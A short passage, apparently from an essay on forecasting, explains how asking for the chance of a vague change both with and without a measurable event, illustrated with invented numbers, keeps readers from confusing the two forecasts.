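Organisers can meet much of this criticism by also asking how likely the change people care about is if the measurable event happens, and if it doesn't. Let *M* be the measurable event and *C* the change, both by 2040. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a respondent gives *M* a 60% chance, and *C* a 50% chance if *M* happens and 5% if it doesn't. The chance of *C* is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 32%, barely half the chance of *M*. Only the forecast of *M* can be scored cleanly, because *C* is still vague, but a reader who sees both figures is much less likely to mistake one for the other. If most experts put P(*C* | *M*) close to P(*C* | not *M*), the organisers have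 picked the wrong thing to measure.
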